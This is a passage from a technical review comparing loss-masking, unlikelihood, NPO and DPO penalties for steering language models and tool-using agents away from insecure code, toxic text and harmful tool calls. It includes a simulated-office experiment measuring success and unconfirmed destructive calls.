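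Most of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's 39.1-point gain came from writing correct programs more often, rather than from better security. Its share of correct programs on these tasks rose from 41.7 to 80.8 per cent, while the share of those programs that were secure rose only from 88.0 to 93.8 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter version's combined score rose 18 points, but the share of its correct programs that were secure stayed at about 92 per cent.

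### Ignoring or penalising toxic text

The experiments on code don't compare a penalty with zero-loss masking. Masking a bad passage is useful only if the model can learn from the text after it, but SafeCoder applies no loss to an insecure program other than the penalty. Dropping the penalty therefore removes the program from training altogether.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, compared the two treatments on toxic text. They wanted a model that could recognise toxic language, as a content moderator must, without writing it. They took OLMo 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, from shortly before the end of its original training and repeated the last 4 billion tokens with about 212 million tokens of Reddit text mixed in. All the Reddit documents had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's original data.

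A classifier sorted the Reddit sentences into harmless (97 million tokens), possibly toxic (81 million) and definitely toxic (34 million). The versions of the model differed in how training treated each group. The last column gives perplexity (lower is better) on harmless Reddit text that was not in the training data.

| Version | Harmless | Possibly toxic | Definitely toxic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
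| Original OLMo | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Harmless sentences only | imitate | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training | imitate | imitate | imitate | 17.41 |
| Zero-loss masking | imitate | ignore | ignore | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | imitate | imitate | penalise | 17.91 |

Each model continued 2,000 prompts, and the results were scored automatically for toxicity. To measure recognition, a simple classifier was trained on the model's internal representations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Masking and unlikelihood training both led to better recognition and less toxic output than ordinary training on the same posts. Training on the harmless sentences alone didn't improve recognition, so the improvement depended on including the toxic sentences in the training data.

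The original OLMo still wrote the least toxic text. Adding toxic posts under either treatment made the model better at recognizing toxicity, but its output was no less toxic than when the posts were left out. Likewise, training on recordings of bad calls with a zero-loss mask can teach an agent to recover from mistakes, but there is no reason to expect it to make fewer of them.

The comparison between masking and unlikelihood is confounded because the two versions treated the possibly toxic sentences differently. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues limited the penalty to the definitely toxic group after finding that a wider one slightly degraded the model. This reflects a difference in how classifier errors affect the two methods. If the classifier wrongly marks a harmless sentence, masking only loses that sentence from training, while unlikelihood trains the model against ordinary words, most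 strongly those to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The perplexities fit this explanation. On harmless Reddit text, perplexity was 17.91 for the penalised model and 17.14 for the masked model, but on general text the two were practically equal (10.83 and 10.82). The damage was confined to text resembling what training had penalised. For an agent, the equivalent text would be correct calls to the same tool. In a smaller experiment with 20 to 320 million toxic tokens, adding more data under masking kept improving recognition and only slightly increased toxic output, while unlikelihood training worked less well with the larger amounts. Each of those results comes from a single training run.

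A second experiment favoured the penalty slightly. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues trained OLMo on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the tokens to avoid. They then asked questions that contained the names:

| Version | Answers with a name (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | 57.5 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary training | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| Zero-loss masking | 4.1 | 20.8 |
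| Unlikelihood | 1.5 | 22.3 |

The original model mostly copied names from the questions. After either treatment, the models wrote "she" or "his novels" instead. The difference in correct answers between the two treatments is within the variation across three training runs.

Masking worked surprisingly well here for a method with no penalty. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write the names was enough. A more specific reason may be that softmax probabilities sum to one. When a training answer used a pronoun or another ordinary word where a name would also fit, likelihood training raised the probability of that word and so lowered the probability of the names.

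Zero-loss masking can therefore suppress a dangerous argument indirectly, if the training data contains many scored alternatives after similar prefixes. Suppose the mask excludes every `all-staff` from the loss, and every scored call goes to a single colleague. The model will learn to write to single colleagues, even when the user wants to write to everyone.

### Masking an agent's failed steps

In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied zero-loss masking to agents that fix bugs in software projects. They trained Qwen3 models on about 18,000 recordings of a larger model doing this work. Even recordings that end in success contain invalid tool calls and wrong arguments. One frequent error was a request to view lines beyond the end of a file, and software corrected the argument during recording. For the remaining errors, a program searched the terminal output for error messages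 and set the loss to zero on each agent response that had caused one.

They made an exception for errors that occur when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests, and kept the ordinary loss on those responses. An agent fixing a bug usually has to make the program fail first, so an error message at that point means the step worked.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, masking raised the share of bugs fixed from 40.2 to 42.2 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 50.4 to 52.6 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, or about ten more bugs each. When the models trained on all tasks together instead of starting with the easy ones, masking raised the share by 2.4 and 3.0 points respectively.

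This is the experiment closest to tool calls, because the masked tokens include actual calls. It shows that an agent can do better at completing tasks when it isn't trained to imitate errors. It doesn't measure harm or show whether a penalty would have helped more.

The method also depends on the tool reporting the error. When the agent sends the payroll file to `all-staff`, the mail system reports success, so a search for error messages misses the call. The call keeps its ordinary loss, and the model learns to imitate it. The same happens when the agent deletes `/home/ana/project`, because it is a valid folder to delete. For dangerous arguments, the label has to come from a rule, a person or a comparison with the right call.

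### From code and posts to tool calls

The RSA pair has the same form as the payroll pair, so the masked losses apply to both unchanged. Training on good tokens should also help with tool calls, and the same output should still need to be scored for both safety and usefulness. But a recipient is wrong only because of what the user requested, while a key length of `1024` is bad for any request and a toxic sentence is toxic after almost any prompt. A model can therefore do well on secure code by learning to avoid certain tokens everywhere, and there is evidence that this explains much of the success.

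Huang and colleagues train the model and also score every token in its vocabulary by how often the token occurs in secure and insecure programs. During generation, they raise or lower each token's logit according to its score. The scores are the same for every prompt, and only the strength of the adjustment varies. With the adjustment, 93.2 per cent of the correct programs from Seed-Coder-8B were secure. When they switched it off and kept the trained weights, the figure fell to 72.5 per cent, almost the same as the 72.8 per cent before this training.

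The adjustment cut the share of HumanEval problems solved from 79.6 to 72.1 per cent, although most of those problems have nothing to do with security. A fixed list would work even worse for recipient arguments, because `all-staff` is the right value whenever the user asks for it.

The insecure code was also far more common than a rare tool-call mistake. After ordinary instruction tuning, the models in SafeCoder's test wrote insecure programs 30 to 41 per cent of the time. Many of the insecure tokens must therefore have had high probabilities, where the unlikelihood penalty is strongest. Its success there gives no reason to expect it to do much about a wrong recipient that the model writes once in 10,000 calls. LPO's penalty doesn't weaken in the same way at low probabilities, but these experiments didn't test it on such rare mistakes either.

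The distance between an unsafe choice and the resulting flaw also matters. Chen and colleagues found that their training worked best when the two were in the same place, as when a program ignores a function's return value. It worked poorly when many legitimate steps came between them, as when a program frees memory and uses it much later. The payroll mistake is of the first kind, but the folder mistake may be of the second. If the agent stores `/home/ana/project` in a variable called `TARGET` and ten steps later runs `rm -r "$TARGET"`, the call that deletes the project contains no wrong token, so the penalty would have to apply to the earlier step.

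## Loss weights, bounds and training stability

A mask determines which tokens a penalty acts on, but not how hard it pushes. Developers usually train on a sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda L_{\text{neg}}$$

The *retain term* is ordinary likelihood training on good text, which preserves wanted behaviour. The negative term is a loss on the bad tokens, such as unlikelihood or the negated log-likelihood, and λ is its weight. Kovalenko and Redchych set λ to 0.3 and use the good call from each pair as retain text. In each of their updates, half of the small batches contain only ordinary conversations.

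λ alone doesn't fix the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.3, a bad token can count thirty times as much as a good one or less than a third as much, depending on what the code divides by.

### What sets the strength of the penalty

Suppose the agent reasons before sending the payroll file, so its turn is 300 tokens long, and the bad turn differs only in the tokens `all`, `-` and `staff`. The table shows each token's weight in the total loss under three ways of adding up the losses.

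| Normalisation | Each bad token | Each good token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty averaged over its 3 tokens, retain term over 300 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | 30 |
| Both averaged over 300 tokens | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.3 |
| Both summed | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

At the prefix where `ana` and `all` compete, the ratio corresponds to α in Welleck and colleagues' formula. Likelihood training on `ana` already pushes `all` down. In the last two rows, unlikelihood adds only 30 per cent to that push, so a developer who saw no effect might wrongly blame the loss. In the first row it adds thirty times as much.

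Kovalenko and Redchych average their unlikelihood loss over the suppression span, which avoids the dilution but makes each token's weight depend on the length of the bad value. With λ at 0.3, a one-token flag has a weight of 0.3, while each token of a six-token address has a weight of 0.05. The first token of a long address therefore gets a weaker penalty than a short flag, even if the address is more dangerous.

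How often each mistake appears in training also matters. Kovalenko and Redchych train for 300 updates of 32 sequences, half of them pairs, so training uses about 4,800 pairs from a collection of nearly 7,600. If ten pairs in the collection showed the payroll mistake, it would appear about six times. A developer can repeat rare pairs more often, but the model may then memorize their exact requests instead of learning the rule. Adding new requests with different files and colleagues would provide the same number of updates with less risk of memorization.

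Under plain gradient descent with small steps, showing a pair ten times has about the same effect as giving it ten times the weight. Real training differs because of gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit. One pair with a weight of ten may push its batch's gradient over the limit, while ten appearances at normal weight in separate batches may all stay below it.

Clipping also doesn't correct a bad balance between the two terms. Suppose the penalty's gradient has length 9 and the retain gradient, at right angles to it, has length 1. Clipping the total to 1, the limit that Kovalenko and Redchych use, divides both by about nine. The retain term then contributes only 0.11 to the step, and repeated steps in a harmful direction can still ruin a model even if each one is small.

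With Adam, the learning rate controls the size of the steps, and λ mainly controls their direction. Adam rescales gradients, so doubling both loss terms changes almost nothing. If a developer trains on the penalty term alone, without the retain term, changing λ also has almost no effect, and a small value such as 0.01 offers no protection.

### Collapse under gradient ascent

Training with the negated log-likelihood keeps lowering the probability of text that the model has almost stopped writing. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result *catastrophic collapse* in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on facts about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. To measure forgetting, they used a statistical test of whether the model's answers resembled those of a model that had never been trained on these authors.

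When the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent came closest to this goal at the sixth update and then quickly moved away from it. Adding a retain term didn't prevent the decline. The model's general usefulness also fell, and it began to write gibberish. In principle a developer could stop training at the best update, but Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping point varied between tasks without any clear pattern.

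Later work has found the same. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reproduced planted text in about 87 per cent of tests at the lowest setting of gradient ascent. At the next setting, four times as high, it scored zero on all 360 questions, including those meant to test its other answers. A test that counted only leaks would have given it a perfect score, and broken tool calls can be mistaken for safe ones in the same way.

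One explanation for the collapse is that the objective is underconstrained. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can keep lowering the probability of the unwanted token indefinitely, either by reducing its logit or by raising others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, adds that gradient ascent doesn't reverse the original training, because the weights depend on the whole training path.

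*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) mixes in likelihood training on safe answers to redirect the updates. In the payroll pair, likelihood training on `ana` also redirects the updates, but the loss still pushes against `all` without limit.

### The arithmetic of NPO

Negative preference optimisation, the remedy of Zhang and colleagues, weakens the push as the bad text becomes less likely. Let *r* be the probability of the bad text under the model in training, divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is

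$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

where β controls how early the push weakens. The slope of log(1 + *r*^β) with respect to log *r* is β*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β). Because the reference model is frozen, log *r* changes only when the log-probability of the bad text changes. Multiplying the slope by 2/β gives the gradient:

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}\;\nabla \log p(\text{bad text})$$

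NPO is therefore gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. If the reference model is a copy of the starting model, *r* and the weight both start at 1. The weight falls towards zero as *r* does.

The weight reaches 0.1 when *r*^β is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.053. The natural logarithm of 0.053 is −2.94, so the log-probability of the bad text must fall by 2.94/β nats. With β at 0.1, that is about 29 nats, which divides the probability by about six trillion. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a β of 0.9, so the log-probability has to fall by only 3.3 nats, which divides the probability by 26.

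The original loss uses the probability of the whole text, so it sums the tokens' log-probabilities. In a ten-token span with β at 0.1, the weight reaches 0.1 once the tokens have lost about 3 nats each. If the code averages the log-probabilities instead, the tokens have to lose about 29 nats each on average, or 290 in total. In effect, averaging divides β by ten, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Kovalenko and Redchych made this mistake in a first round of training, which pushed the bad spans about 30 nats per token below the reference.

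Dangerous arguments are short, so even the correct sum can act too late. If the penalty covers only `all`, that token's log-probability has to fall by the full 29 nats, which would take its probability from 0.5 to less than one in ten trillion. A developer can choose β based on the reduction they want. Reducing a probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million takes 4.6 nats, and the weight reaches 0.1 at that point if β is about 0.64.

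The next table shows how many nats a bad token loses when it starts at a probability of 0.0001. It repeats the earlier simplified calculation, with the same step size of 0.1 and all other logits held fixed.

| Loss | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| NPO, β = 0.9 | 5.7 | 8.3 |
| NPO, β = 0.1 | 29 | 53 |
| Negated log-likelihood | 100 | 1,000 |

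NPO never stops completely, but ten times as many steps add only a few nats when β is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple two-class model. The weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO.

Unlikelihood also weakens as the bad token becomes rare, but its weight relative to gradient ascent is *p*/(1 − *p*), which depends only on the current probability. For a token at 0.0001, the weight is about 0.0001 before training begins. NPO's weight depends on how far the probability has moved from its starting value, so it pushes on that token at full strength at first and eases off later. If the model instead starts with a probability of 99 per cent on `all`, unlikelihood has the advantage because it pushes almost as hard as it can, while NPO starts as weakly as the negated log-likelihood.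 The choice between them should depend on how often the model makes the mistake at the prefixes in the training data.

NPO worked best with a retain term. When Zhang and colleagues made the model forget a tenth of the authors, they raised the retain weight from 0 to 5, and general usefulness improved throughout. Forgetting improved up to a weight of 2, then got worse. It may have improved at first because the retain text preserved normal sentence patterns while NPO removed the facts. For larger deletions they used weights of 5 and 12. If the retain weight is instead fixed at one, weights of 2, 5 and 12 correspond to λ of about 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08. These values are a poor guide for a three-token span because the forgotten answers were whole sentences.

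### When the push fades too soon

A penalty that fades can also leave forgetting incomplete. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen unlearning methods on models of three sizes. It measured the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the forgotten token minus that of its strongest competitor, at the position where the model was least certain. In 41 of 42 cases, the margin stayed higher than in a model that had never seen the forgotten text. Further training on 20 of the forgotten examples brought back much of the rest.

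Yin and colleagues explain this, for NPO and similar losses, as a balance between two opposing effects. The loss pushes the forgotten token's probability down less as that probability falls, while retain text with similar wording keeps pushing it up. Training settles where the two effects cancel, and more passes through the data don't help. In the payroll pair, the retain term helps the developer at the exact prefix, because raising `ana` lowers `all`. Retain examples from other conversations, in which the user does want to write to `all-staff`, would push the probability of `all` back up. Later fine-tuning on such conversations could also bring the mistake back.

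Their remedy keeps the original loss and adds a second push that aims at a target. With *m* as the margin and *m*\* as the target, the added loss on a token is

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1 + e^{\kappa(m - m^*)}\right)$$

With κ at 5, the push stays near full strength until the margin is within about a nat of the target, then drops towards zero. The method made the forgetting more durable, as text recovered after retraining had an average overlap score of 0.18 with the forgotten answers instead of 0.41. But a measure of retained ability fell sharply, from 0.27 to 0.11, on a single evaluator.

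A developer could use the same formula with a fixed target, though this extrapolates from unlearning to tool calls. A margin of −14 nats makes `all` about a million times less likely than its competitor, and the push against `all` wouldn't depend on how rare it was to begin with. The margin is the difference between two logits, so the loss raises only the strongest competitor. If that competitor is `everyone`, the developer should measure the margin against `ana` instead.

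Some bounded losses are a poor fit for tool-call arguments. *BLADE* (2026) makes the model less certain at unwanted tokens until the entropy reaches a set fraction of its maximum, which keeps both the loss and its gradient bounded. Uncertainty is acceptable when the goal is to forget a fact, but an agent that is uncertain about the recipient may send the payroll file to a random colleague.

### Weighting tokens in tool-use training

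Developers can also change the weights of good tokens. In *TL-Training*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) found errors in 17 per cent of 12,247 recorded tool-use conversations written by GPT-4, and applied zero-loss masking to the wrong calls. They also found that when two earlier models chose the wrong tool, its name often began like the right one, and correcting the first wrong token was enough for the model to finish the name correctly.

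They therefore raised the weight of *key tokens*, which are the first token of a tool's name and any later tokens that distinguish it from similar names. The weight is the number of other tokens in the name divided by the number of key tokens, with a minimum of one and a maximum set by the developer. In a six-token name with two key tokens, each key token counts double.

A final stage of reinforcement learning scored each call. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, trained on only 1,217 conversations, filled in the arguments correctly in 57.9 per cent of cases on one test, compared with 42.1 per cent for GPT-4o. On another test it scored 42.9 and GPT-4o scored 50.5. The training combined masking, weighting and reinforcement learning, so these results don't isolate the effect of the weights.

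The scores in that final stage are poorly suited to dangerous arguments. A call that software can't read gets −2 and one with a missing argument gets −0.5, but a call with a wrong value gets only −0.25. Sending the payroll file to `all-staff` would therefore get a smaller penalty than omitting the recipient, which harms nobody. A developer who wants the penalties to reflect harm would have to reverse that order.

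Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, sort tokens into boilerplate and reasoning automatically. They take 1 per cent of the training data, pair each request with the answer to a different request, and train a copy of the model on these mismatched pairs. They class tokens that become easier to predict as boilerplate, since those tokens don't depend on the request, and the rest as reasoning. During the main training, whichever group has the higher loss gets more weight.

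With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the average score over four tool-use tests rose from 55.4 with equal weights to 60.0. Fixed weights based on a pattern search for formatting lowered it to 49.3. The shuffling test looks promising for recipients because the right token after `"to": "` depends on the request, so the test should class `ana` as reasoning and the surrounding braces as boilerplate.

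*ResT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement-learning method that initially gives more weight to low-entropy tokens, such as format markers and tool names, because they make the gradient less noisy. As training goes on, it shifts weight from the format to arguments and reasoning. It divides all weights by their average so that this shift doesn't change the size of the update.

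They also tried raising the weight of tool-call tokens in ordinary fine-tuning. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy on multi-turn tasks fell from 14.25 per cent with equal weights to 13.50 per cent with the higher weight. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it rose from 43.00 to 48.25 per cent, but this only recovered the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, since the untrained model had scored 48.00 per cent.

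Good examples are sometimes enough without special loss weights. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that pick the right tool but write its arguments in the wrong language, such as an English dish name in a Spanish food order. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct calls fixed much of the problem. Reinforcement learning with rewards for individual arguments added only small gains, mostly on unfamiliar tools.

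All these methods change how strongly the model learns from good calls, but none adds a penalty at the prefix of a known mistake. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) argues that only a few bad tokens contribute useful gradient and the rest add noise. That supports suppressing a narrow span, if the developer can identify the useful tokens.

### Collapse through control tokens

Tool calls are vulnerable in a way that prose is not, because they depend on control tokens, such as the markers that open and close a call and end the agent's turn. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on 300 multi-step tasks. Each attempt earned a reward of one if both its final result and its sequence of calls were right, and zero otherwise.

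The first model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, initially kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then stray call markers appeared in its replies. Eventually, most of its output was the marker that opens a call followed immediately by the one that ends the turn. Hao and colleagues attribute the collapse to sudden rises in the probability of these control tokens.

The model could still use tools after reinforcement learning. On a separate benchmark that uses a different call format, its score fell only slightly, from 26.0 to 24.75. When the same benchmark used the format from training, its score fell from 31.6 to zero. This is good evidence that the damage was tied to the format, but it doesn't explain why the control tokens rose. Squeezing might contribute, since control tokens are often likely alternatives where one part of a turn ends and another begins.

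The table shows the average percentage of multi-step tasks that each model solved at the end of training.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 16.75 | 20.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 17.25 | 0.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with supervised training | 20.0 | 23.25 |

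In the last row, the supervised stages used correct solutions to tasks on which every attempt had failed. Alternating prevented the collapse in both models, but supervised fine-tuning alone gave most of the same improvement over the untrained models. A version that added written analyses of the model's attempts scored 25.75 and 19.5. Just replacing one attempt in eight with a correct solution didn't help, and the models scored 1.5 and zero.

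Supervised training before reinforcement learning protected only one of the two models. Hao and colleagues attribute the failure on the other, Qwen3, to a format mismatch. Qwen3 expects a marked space for reasoning, even an empty one, but the supervised examples left it out while the later prompts included it. Alternating between supervised training and reinforcement learning also lowered the first model's score on the benchmark with the unfamiliar call format, from 26.0 to 8.75.

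These experiments didn't use unlikelihood or NPO, but a penalty on a bad call can also disturb the markers around it. The retain term should therefore include complete correct calls, with their closing markers, in the format the agent will use. Training on the good recipient alone wouldn't protect those markers.

A falling probability of correct calls may give early warning of training collapse. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) followed an agent that answers questions with a search tool. At first its rewards rose while the likelihood of correct responses stayed flat. Between about steps 60 and 120, that likelihood fell slowly, but rewards kept rising and the gradients looked normal, so a developer watching only rewards and gradient size would have had no reason to stop. After that, the likelihood dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed.

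## A controlled test on tool calls

Kovalenko and Redchych trained a small model with unlikelihood, NPO and DPO on thousands of bad tool calls, and compared each version with a control that only got more good examples. None of the three beat the control on new kinds of task, and all three did much worse with unfamiliar tools. SafeCoder's unlikelihood term, by contrast, had made program code more secure.

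### A simulated office

The experiments run in EffectWorld, a program that simulates the software around an agent. Its training domain is an office with 18 tools for contacts, a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool has a declaration of what it does. A *pure* tool only computes something, such as the date of next Friday. A *read* tool looks at the stored data, a *write* tool changes it in a way the user can correct later, and a *destructive* tool does something nobody can undo. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. The declaration also lists which records a call reads and writes, and whether repeating the call would change anything further.

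These declarations let a program, the *replay verifier*, judge an agent's behaviour without a human or a second language model. It runs the agent's recorded calls again on a fresh copy of the data and checks them against three rules. The user must have confirmed every destructive call, the agent must not repeat a write that creates a duplicate, and it must read a record before changing it. To pass a task, the agent must follow these rules, reach the requested result, give the right facts in its answer and leave everything else unchanged.

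The declarations apply to tools, not to their arguments. If the payroll example took place in EffectWorld, sending the file to Ana or to `all-staff` would be a destructive call, and either call would follow the rules if the user had confirmed it. The wrong recipient would show up only as a wrong result or an unintended change.

A scripted user answers the agent's questions and confirms its proposals. The agent can work in *stepwise* mode, making one call per turn, or in *program* mode, where it can make several calls in one turn and use the results of earlier calls in later ones. The scores below are for program mode unless stated otherwise.

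Kovalenko and Redchych tested each model on three sets of tasks:

- The *test split* has 498 office tasks of the nine kinds used in training, such as cancelling an event or replying to an email.
- The *hard split* has 775 office tasks. It adds six distracting tools from other domains and eight new kinds of task, including requests about an email that doesn't exist and requests that mention a first name shared by two contacts.
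- The *shopping split* has 547 tasks in an online shop. None of its 17 tools appears in training, and the irreversible actions are buying, cancelling an order and requesting a refund.

### The adapter and the pairs

The main model was Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Kovalenko and Redchych froze its weights and trained an *adapter*, a set of small added matrices with 26 million weights. They took this design from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who use it in *LUNE* to make models forget facts. LUNE uses ordinary likelihood training on replacement text, such as "The capital of France is not Paris," rather than a penalty. Replacement text of this kind doesn't help an agent that must not delete a folder, because it would only deny the deletion. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore kept the adapter but changed the loss.

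The adapter first learned from about 21,000 good conversations, of which 5,976 came from EffectWorld and the rest from public collections. This stage raised success from 53 to 99 per cent on the test split, from 52 to 82 on the hard split and from 74 to 83 in the shop. Training with each penalty then started from this adapter.

The penalties used 7,580 pairs, which cover 18 classes of mistake from three sources:

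- Thirteen classes come from rules that spoil a correct turn. One rule invents a tool, for example, and another repeats a write that creates a duplicate.
- Four classes come from a program that finds wasted calls, much as a compiler finds wasted instructions. It removes or merges calls in a recorded solution, replays the shorter version and keeps the change only if the final data are the same. The wasteful turn becomes the bad example.
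- One class comes from public data. The good turn is a tool call, and the bad turn is a stock refusal in which the model says it doesn't have a suitable tool.

Unlikelihood and NPO act only on the suppression span. In a pair like the payroll calls, that span is just the recipient. But when the good turn is a question to the user and the bad turn is a deletion, the two turns differ from the first token, so the span includes the marker that opens the call, the tool's name and the argument names. Much of this training therefore penalised whole actions.

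Every model trained for 300 updates from the same starting point, and the control used only ordinary likelihood training. The control therefore had the same amount of positive training as the penalised models, but apparently not on the same text, because it drew only on the ordinary conversations while they also learned from the good turns in the pairs. A control trained on those good turns without their bad counterparts would have been a stricter test.

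DPO also differed from the other two penalties in that it compared whole turns and had full weight. The factor of 0.3 that scaled the other two scaled DPO's likelihood term instead.

### A first round that failed unnoticed

The first attempt at this comparison went badly wrong, for three reasons.

The suppression span ran to the end of the bad turn, so it included the tool call's closing tag and the end-of-turn token, both of which good calls also need.

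The second error was in NPO's scale. As described earlier, the code averaged the log-probabilities instead of summing them, so the penalty stayed in effect for far too long.

The test also used the wrong reference model, the original Qwen3-4B without the adapter that the penalties started from. Ordinary training on good conversations had already made the bad spans about 7 nats per token less likely than under the original model, so a correctly scaled NPO loss would have treated them as sufficiently suppressed before the first update.

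The errors in scale and reference partly hid each other. For a ten-token span that is 70 nats below the reference, NPO with β at 0.1 would start with about 0.2 per cent of its normal push if the log-probabilities were correctly summed, and about 66 per cent if they were averaged. These figures are calculated from the NPO formula, not measured. A developer who had fixed only the averaging would have found that NPO did almost nothing, and might have blamed the method.

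All the penalised models did worse than their control. They scored 37 to 79 per cent on the hard split, where the control scored 83, and 16 to 65 per cent in the shop, where it scored 80. The NPO model got stuck repeating tokens in 48 per cent of the hard-split tasks. The NPO and DPO models left between 29 and 68 per cent of their tool calls unclosed, so they had learned not to finish their calls. In the training curves, the negative loss went to zero, as it would in a successful run, so the damage appeared only when the models had to carry out tasks.

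In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) saw a similar gap between the training figures and the agent's behaviour. Tang compared 16 DPO settings for a customer-service agent, using pairs from points where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions. In some settings the good actions became less likely than under the reference model, which is the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Those agents lost earlier skills, even though the margin between good and bad actions was larger than in the successful runs. The settings that improved the agent kept the good actions at least as likely as before. A developer can therefore track the likelihood of the good actions as well as the negative loss.

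### The corrected results

Kovalenko and Redchych corrected all three errors and retrained the models. The table shows the new results. An unintended change affects something outside the task, such as an order the user hadn't mentioned.

| | Control | Unlikelihood | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test split, success (%) | 99.4 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Hard split, success (%) | 81.3 | 77.8 | 77.4 | 78.7 |
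| Shop, success (%) | 83.7 | 62.9 | 71.3 | 67.1 |
| Shop, unconfirmed destructive calls | 24 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Shop, tasks with unintended changes (%) | 5.9 | 20.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

On familiar tasks the penalties did little harm in program mode, although unlikelihood lowered stepwise success from 100 to 95.6 per cent. On the hard split, unlikelihood scored 3.5 points below the control, NPO 3.9 and DPO 2.6. In the shop the gaps were 20.8, 12.4 and 16.6 points. All six differences are larger than chance variation between tasks would explain. The three penalised models also did worse in the shop than the original Qwen3-4B, which solved 74.4 per cent of the tasks without an adapter.

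Unconfirmed destructive calls fell from 24 to 16 under both unlikelihood and NPO, and to 5 under DPO. But under unlikelihood, the share of shopping tasks with unintended changes rose from 5.9 to 20.7 per cent, or from about 32 tasks to about 113. Dangerous arguments are more likely to show up in this second measure, because a confirmed call with the wrong order number still changes the wrong order. The model trained with unlikelihood also broke the verifier's rules more often on the hard split, with about 33 violations in 775 tasks compared with about 3 for the control.

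DPO did better on both safety measures and made no violations on the hard split. However, it failed one in three shopping tasks, compared with one in six for the control. Some of the safety improvement may come from inaction, since an agent can't make an unconfirmed purchase if it never reaches the purchase step.

### Penalties that spread to similar actions

The losses in the shop were largest where a correct action resembled one that training had penalised. In one class of pairs, training penalised using separate calls for several office tasks that a single call could complete. In the shop, some users ask the agent to add several items to the cart, and unlikelihood training reduced success on these requests from 96 to 30 per cent.

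The original mistake was harmless. Separate calls waste time, but they reach the right result, and the verifier would have passed them. Penalizing a slightly inefficient action seems to have made the model fail at a task that the control nearly always completed.

A similar thing happened when a user asked for a product that the shop didn't stock. The right response is to look for it and then say that it isn't available. Success fell from 72 per cent to 28 under unlikelihood and 46 under NPO. Several classes of pairs penalise an agent for answering in words when it should have made a call, and a truthful "we don't have that" closely resembles those answers. On the hard split, the penalised models also became worse at saying that an event didn't exist. The control handled all such requests correctly, compared with 60 per cent for unlikelihood, 74 for NPO and 85 for DPO.

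Unlikelihood training pushes harder on more probable tokens, which may have made this worse. In a bad call, the most probable tokens are often the brackets, argument names and other parts that good calls share, as in the six-token address where the push fell on everything except `all`. The suppression span excludes a shared ending but still includes shared text in the middle. The published results don't give probabilities for single tokens, so this explanation is a guess.

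The penalties most consistently changed how readily the model made calls. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark, includes 240 requests that none of the offered tools can serve. The control correctly declined 186 of them, DPO 165, unlikelihood 159 and NPO 140. On BFCL's multi-turn conversations, unlikelihood scored 3.8 points higher than the control but only 1.2 points higher than the adapter that both started from, because the control had dropped 2.6 points from that adapter.

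### Separating the classes

To find out which pairs had these effects, Kovalenko and Redchych ran unlikelihood training twice more, once without the stock refusals and once with only the stock refusals.

| Pairs used | Hard split (%) | Shop (%) | Unconfirmed calls in shop | Irrelevant requests declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 81.3 | 83.7 | 24 | 77.5 |
| All 18 classes | 77.8 | 62.9 | 16 | 66.2 |
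| All except refusals | 78.7 | 66.0 | 23 | 74.2 |
| Refusals only | 78.7 | 87.8 | 16 | 36.2 |

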